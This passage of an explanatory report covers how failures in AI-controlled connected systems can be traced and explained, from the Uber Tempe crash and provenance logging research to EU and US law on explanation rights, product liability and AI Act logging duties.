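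The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which investigators could not have discovered from the car's logs alone. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had no safety division or company safety plan. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

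Even in this record, a communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun to slow before the operator took the wheel. The NTSB could check the car's movements against data from separate Volvo modules, but it relied on Uber's data for the labels and predicted paths.

Because the sensor data had survived, Uber could run it through a later version of the software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. But the new version contained many changes, so the test does not show which of them led to the improvement.

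### Following one event through many machines

The Tempe investigators got most of their data from one company, but the evidence in the office building is spread across a sensor, a gateway, a server and a valve. Nothing marks which log entries belong together. Large websites have the same problem, because one search can involve thousands of machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's solution, called distributed tracing.

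Each request gets a trace number, and every machine that works on it passes the number along. The system records each piece of work, called a span, with its own number, a start and end time, and the number of the span that requested it. An engineer can then collect all the spans for one request and arrange them in a tree.

The links also help correct clocks, because a machine can't receive a message before another has sent it. Suppose the heating server sends the command to close the valve at 18:10:00 and receives confirmation at 18:10:02, both by its own clock. The valve's log records the closure at 18:08:31. Since the valve must have closed between the two messages, its clock is between 89 and 91 seconds slow.

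Google built Dapper mainly to find out why services were slow, and some of its design choices would not suit an accident investigation. It can record as few as one request in thousands, and at that rate a valve that closes twice a day would rarely appear in the records. To protect privacy, Dapper also leaves out the contents of messages, so an investigator would learn that the top-floor sensor had sent a reading but not that the reading was 24 °C. Dapper was easy to install because nearly all of Google's programs communicated through the same software library, but devices from different makers usually share no such library.

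A tree also represents a forecast poorly, because each span has one parent but a forecast draws on many readings. A provenance graph allows any number of links. A widely used standard from the World Wide Web Consortium has three kinds of node: entities, which are pieces of data; activities, which are processes; and agents, which are the people, programs or devices responsible. Most arrows point backwards in time, so the command to close the valve would point to the policy that issued it, the policy to the forecast it used, and the forecast to the model and readings that produced it.

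Wang, Hassan and colleagues built such graphs for smart homes in *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (2018). They found that existing logs might record motion at a camera at 11:13 but could not show why a light came on at 11:14, because nothing linked the two events. Their system, ProvThings, adds recording code to the automation apps and to the programs that represent each device on a central platform, so the devices need no changes. The researchers tested it on Samsung's SmartThings with 26 known attacks. It added about 5% to response times and needed 260 KB of storage a day.

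If the office building's vent rule and heating rule ran on one such platform, the graph would link the warm room to the open vent and the open vent to the heating that stayed off. It would not link the closed heating valve to the falling temperatures, because that effect travels through the air, not through software.

### What the IoXT proposal would record

Georgiades's IoXT proposal of August 2026 would extend the trace back to the physical measurement and forward to the physical result. Each record has eight parts, shown here for the drifted sensor.

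| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Top-floor temperature sensor 1 |
| Time | Sunday, 18:09:00 |
| Trace number | The number shared by all records behind this valve command |
| Parents | None for a sensor reading; for a forecast, the readings it used |
| Version | Calibration 12 |
| Context | Degrees Celsius, top floor |
| Quality | Clock accurate to within 2 milliseconds |
| Integrity | A hash, which is a short code calculated from the record that changes if anyone edits it |

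Similar records would identify the model and policy versions. Gateways would have to pass on all of this information or report what they had lost. This could have revealed that the outdoor sensor was reporting in Fahrenheit, because each reading would have arrived with its unit.

After an incident, every component would preserve its records for the relevant period, though that period may be difficult to determine. If the gateway keeps 24 hours of data, an engineer who arrives on Monday morning can still save Sunday evening's readings, but not those from the earlier week when the sensor began to drift.

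Georgiades measures how much of a trace survives by its completeness, which is the number of links an auditor can verify divided by the number required. Suppose the rules for the heating valve require eight links.

| Required link | Verified on Monday? |
|---|---|
| Calibration record to sensor | No, a technician had overwritten it |
| Sensor to reading | Yes |
| Reading to gateway message | Yes |
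| Gateway message to model input | Yes |
| Model input and model version to forecast | Yes |
| Forecast and policy version to decision | Yes |
| Decision to command | Yes |
| Command to valve movement | No, the valve sent no confirmation |

Completeness = 6 / 8 = 0.75.

Georgiades's "No Orphan Actuation" rule requires a critical action to have a completeness of 1 or an explicit mark that its trace is degraded. The closure at ten past six would therefore count as untraceable unless the system had marked it. An investigator who sees the mark knows that the trace is partial, although the mark doesn't restore the missing evidence.

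The score has two weaknesses. It gives every link equal weight, although the missing calibration record matters most here because it might have revealed the drift. It also depends on who writes the list of required links, which Georgiades leaves to each industry. If the supplier required only the six links that survived, the same records would score 1.

Another of his measures, the age of the evidence, could hide a stale reading because it is the time between an action and the newest record behind it. If the outdoor reading is one minute old and the top-floor reading is a day old, the evidence counts as one minute old. The age of the oldest required reading would be a safer measure for the building.

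### Searching backwards and forwards

With the links in place, an investigator can search the graph in either direction. A reverse query starts from an action a and finds every sensor s with a path to it:

S(a) = { s : s ⇝ a }.

For Sunday's closure, the answer might be the top-floor, lobby and outdoor sensors. A forward query starts from a suspect sensor and finds every action its readings reached between times t₀ and t₁:

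A(s; [t₀, t₁]) = { a : s ⇝ a during that period }.

If the top-floor sensor had been drifting since Thursday, this query might also return a two-hour closure on Friday night that nobody noticed. *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things* (2024) describes two similar searches, "why provenance" and "what provenance", in a system for ordinary smart-home users. Forward queries may have to follow data into other organisations. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) gives an example in which readings from a smart home also feed a city council's planning service.

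Both queries show only which parts were involved. To find the cause, the engineer still has to correct a reading and rerun the model. The trace preserves the inputs and identifies which version of the model to run, so the engineer can do this if the supplier has kept a copy of that version.

Georgiades offers requirements and formulas but no working system, so his paper doesn't show what resources the records would require or whether they would help anyone find a fault sooner. The best evidence that fuller records help is still the benchmark of failed AI agents, where full traces nearly doubled a judge's accuracy at finding the failed step.

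### Cost, privacy and control

A temperature reading can fit into two bytes, while a record with all eight parts might need 200. Ten sensors that report every minute would produce 14,400 of these records a day, or about 2.9 MB. A server could store this easily, but a battery-powered sensor would have to transmit a hundred times as much data as it would for the readings alone. Georgiades therefore lets small devices send a reference or a hash and leave the details to a gateway. ProvThings also saves space by recording only the operations that affect security. This works if its designers know in advance which operations matter, but that is harder to predict for accidental faults than for known attacks.

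Detailed records can also compromise privacy, since a log of every light, door and motion sensor shows when a house is empty. Leaving out message contents, as Dapper does, would also remove the false 24 °C value that the investigator needs. Georgiades suggests limiting who can see each part of a trace and how long anyone may keep it, but he doesn't work out how an investigator would get access after an accident.

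Someone may also alter the evidence. Noura, Salman and colleagues warn in *DistLog* that modern attacks on connected devices can destroy or modify log files, and they propose distributing the logs. In *Transparent and Tamper-Proof Event Ordering in the Internet of Things Platforms* (2022), a gateway builds provenance graphs and the system validates events in blocks, as a blockchain does. ProvThings offers less protection because it assumes that the devices and the central platform can be trusted. Even a perfectly protected log proves only that nobody changed a reading after the sensor sent it, so the drifted sensor's 24 °C would pass every integrity check.

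The hardest problem may be that different companies hold the records. *Holistic Explainability Requirements for End-to-End Machine Learning in IoT Cloud Systems* (Nguyen, Phung and colleagues, 2021) studies a service that predicts equipment failures at mobile-phone base stations. A telephone company owns the stations, a maintenance company provides the predictions, and other firms supply equipment and electricity. If a false prediction sends a technician to the wrong job, someone has to find the model that made the prediction, then trace how its developers trained it and where their data came from. That may require explanations from several companies.

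Nguyen and colleagues recommend asking each party, before development starts, what it will need explained, by whom and why. In their example, the station owner wants to know why a prediction arrived late, while the developers need the maintenance company to account for the quality of its data. Existing tools can track datasets, training runs or data quality, but the researchers found none that covered all these needs. Their case also lacked the baselines that attribution methods require, so a SHAP score would have been hard to interpret. They describe a way to collect these requirements but do not test whether it makes failures easier to explain.

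### Systems that explain themselves

Even when a trace is complete, someone still has to read it. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, review research on systems that would explain their own behaviour while running. They require an explanation to include the behaviour, the important factors behind it and at least one reason. Logs alone do not qualify, and neither do LIME or SHAP scores, which rank inputs and leave the reader to work out the reason.

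Beyer and colleagues kept 105 studies from 507 search results. Only 24 met their definition, and they admit they judged some of those generously. Most of the 24 describe a concept or a small prototype. One proposal for smart homes attaches an explaining component to each part of the system, and a central program combines their findings into text. A prototype detects unusual behaviour in a model car and matches it to a list of learned causes.

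The review proposes six levels of explainability, from 0 for no explanation to 5 for a system that can explain its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to anyone affected. At level 2, a system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it without being asked. Such a system might have told the caretaker on Sunday evening that the heating was off because the top floor read 24 °C while the other rooms were at 15 °C. He could then have opened the valve before the pipe froze.

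But the system would have to detect that something was odd. If it treated the 24 °C reading as normal, it would either send no message or report that the building was warm, which would match its calculation but be false. A self-explaining system therefore needs some independent check on its sensors, and its designers should keep the underlying records so that people can check the explanation.

### What researchers still need to find out

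The first open question is how little a system can record and still be traceable. Georgiades suggests studying compact formats, selective logging and records that become more detailed when something looks wrong. The last idea would save the most power, but it would not have helped on Sunday, when the software detected nothing wrong.

He also asks how a trace should express uncertainty about time, and how it can be preserved when a model changes or moves between a local device and the cloud. Equipment from different makers would have to preserve the same information, which requires companies to agree with each other as well as solve engineering problems. Security researchers have to protect the records from attackers while still giving investigators enough detail.

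Beyer and colleagues find no accepted way to measure whether a self-explaining system's explanations are good, and none of the systems they reviewed had been tested for robustness. They also want research on when these systems should explain themselves, because people will learn to ignore a system that explains everything.

Georgiades calls for tests of whole systems, including whether reverse and forward queries return the right answers. A useful experiment would plant drifted sensors, delayed messages and wrong units in a test building, then ask engineers to find them. Half the engineers would get the devices' ordinary logs and the other half a linked trace. Comparing how often and how quickly each group found the faults would show whether the extra records are worth keeping. Removing one part of the trace at a time would show which parts a small sensor could safely leave out.

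## What explanation does the law require after a failure?

Suppose the burst pipe leaves ice on the office stairs, and a woman who works there slips and breaks her wrist. She wants to know why the heating was off, and she wants compensation. European Union (EU) law deals with these separately. Its rights to an explanation mostly cover decisions about particular people, such as refusing someone a loan, so they probably wouldn't entitle her to one. Under its new product liability rules, she could get compensation even if nobody finds out why the valve closed.

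### Automated decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such a decision is lawful, the person can usually request human review. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

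Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. The Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed a credit agency's automated check, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Sending her the algorithm would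 not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be appropriate.

The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The Court did not say how close an approximation has to be, so a company that relies on LIME would have difficulty knowing whether its explanations comply.

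A company can't refuse access simply by calling the information a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

None of this helps the woman with the broken wrist. The valve closed because of room temperatures, not information about her, and nobody made a decision about her. It would be different if a landlord's software had cut off one tenant's heating because it predicted he would not pay.

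### The AI Act's duties, and when they start

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
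|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The system records events automatically, and each company keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | A report to the national authority within 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | An account of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements |

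The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report can be incomplete, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), but the provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. In the office building, this would stop the supplier from retraining the model on Monday afternoon and losing the version that failed.

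The right in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* is broader than the GDPR's in that it covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. An employer could not avoid it by having a manager approve each rejection. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

These duties have little effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties and the rules that define high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators said they postponed them because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

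It is less clear when Articles 73 and 86 apply, because neither is in the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Read literally, the Act already requires companies to report serious incidents and explain decisions. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet. The Latvian central bank's page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports, which is probably the better reading. The Omnibus also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, so some may run for years without a legal duty to keep logs.

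Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, though they have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. This duty falls on the developer of a language model, not on a company that uses the model in a heating controller.

The heating controller may not be high-risk. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of heating, but only as part of critical infrastructure, and one office building is unlikely to qualify. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, software meant solely for efficiency or convenience has no safety function, and the supplier would probably describe its controller that way. However, the definition still includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. Even if a court classed the controller as high-risk on this ground, the injured woman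 would get no explanation, because Article 86 excludes safety components in infrastructure, including the heating supply, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out.

### Compensation without a full explanation

Her best route is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must have it in national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or first used after 8 December. Products sold earlier remain under a 1985 directive, which leaves the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them without the help the new one provides. Suppose the owner buys the heating system in 2027 and the freeze comes the following winter.

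The new directive counts software as a product, and it counts the cloud forecasting service as a component if the heating cannot work as intended without it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court could decide whether the heating was defective from what it did on a freezing night, without knowing how the network arrived at its forecast.

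| What the injured woman has to show | How the directive helps her |
|---|---|
| That her claim is plausible | The court can then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, in a form she can easily understand |
| That the heating system was defective | The court presumes this if the supplier fails to disclose the evidence, if the system broke a relevant safety rule, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
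| That the defect caused her injury | The court presumes this if the injury is typical of such a defect |
| Either of these, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult | The court presumes it if she shows that it is likely |

Heating that stays off all night in a hard frost might well count as an obvious malfunction. Frozen pipes are a typical result, but a fall on the stairs is a less direct one, so she might need the last presumption for the causal link. A neural network and the logs of several companies are a good example of technical complexity. Besides this complexity, she has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the supplier can rebut every presumption with its own evidence.

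The directive also makes it harder for companies to blame one another, as the suppliers could over the Fahrenheit reading. The maker of a complete heating system is liable for defective components that it built in or connected. If several companies are liable, the injured woman can claim the full amount from any of them, and a technician's failure to calibrate a sensor would not reduce what they owe her. The court must also consider how a product can be expected to behave alongside other connected products, which would cover the rule that opened the roof vent. Her case would be harder if the owner had bought the sensor, gateway and model separately, because she would have to identify the defective product.

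The supplier could argue that the top-floor sensor was accurate when sold and drifted later. That defence fails if the defect is in software the supplier controls, and she could argue that the software should have rejected an implausible reading. In many countries the supplier could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The network's opacity would hardly prove this, because the supplier would have found the defect by feeding the network one false reading before release.

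These rules help the building's owner less because they compensate only people, not companies, and exclude property used only for business. The owner would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other national law.

A presumption can settle the claim without identifying the fault, so the supplier might pay for the broken wrist while the drifted sensor stays on the wall. Suppliers have a reason to keep good records because they may have to rebut a presumption, but a log can also prove the case against them. The directive requires them to disclose only evidence they have. A supplier that withholds a log clearly risks the presumption of a defect, but it is less clear whether a supplier that never kept one does. A log may also be deleted before the injured person sues. That person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, whereas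 the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

### Data from connected products

The building's owner can get some of the evidence under the EU's Data Act of 2023, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025. The Act gives the user of a connected product access to the data the product generates. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product, which here means the building's owner and not the injured woman. The company holding the data must provide what it can readily obtain, free of charge, along with the information needed to interpret it. The owner can have the data sent to an investigator. Manufacturers must also design products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily access the data.

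For the heating system, this should cover the sensors' readings, their units and the valve's recorded positions. It would probably not cover the network's forecast, because the Act's preamble excludes information that a company infers from the data with complex algorithms. The owner could therefore learn what entered the model and what the valve did afterwards, but not what happened in between. The data holder can insist on protection for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse access.

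### The company that must explain may not have the evidence

Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law is getting better at identifying who has a legal duty, but that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence, because several companies may each hold part of it. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds applied to its answer.

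Once Article 86 takes effect, an employer that rejects an applicant because hiring software gave her a low score will have to explain the decision. The employer has her application and the score, but the software supplier set the threshold and wrote the instructions. A third company runs the language model and may have replaced it since the employer tested the software. Jankov and Piernot warn that without a record of versions, it can be impossible to establish which configuration produced the result.

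The Dun & Bradstreet case avoided this problem because the duty fell on the agency that had calculated the score. The Court had held in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Article 86 instead puts the duty on the deployer. This is convenient for the applicant, who knows which employer rejected her, but the employer then depends on its suppliers.

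The AI Act will partly address this through contracts. Article 25 requires a provider and the companies that supply parts of its system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. The agreement helps the provider, but the employer would still need a similar promise in its own contract.

Authorities can demand more than individuals can. The Omnibus lets the AI Office order companies to provide access to a system, explain how it works and keep the relevant data. These powers cover many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. They would not cover a heating supplier that built its controller with another company's model.

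### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its rule on credit is older and more specific than the EU's. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a person refused credit is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that she scored too low or did not meet its internal standards. An acceptable reason might be that her card balances were too high for her credit limits. The rule applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so she does not have to show that it was automated.

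Lenders usually give no more than four reasons, so someone has to decide which inputs mattered most. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method, such as comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified or with all applicants. As with the pump alarm, different baselines can give different but equally correct answers, so two lenders using the same model could give the same applicant different reasons.

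### Does a right to an explanation help?

Consumer groups think an explanation is essential. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why a company made it. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

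An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes Article 86 but expects it to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made the broader objection that people harmed by an algorithm usually want somebody to put things right, which an explanation may not do. They saw more promise in audits, in which outsiders test a system by examining its inputs and outputs.

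The case for explanations is strongest when the person receiving one can recognise a mistake. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of a bankruptcy can object if she has never been bankrupt. She is much less likely to discover discrimination this way, because one truthful explanation of her case does not show how the lender treats other people. An audit can compare thousands of cases, but it may miss a mistake in her record.

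Enforcing the right also takes persistence. The Austrian customer complained to the data protection authority, won a final court decision, and then had to return to court to have it enforced. The contract was worth only €10 a month. Most people would give up sooner, so the right will probably do more good where authorities or consumer groups pursue cases on their behalf.
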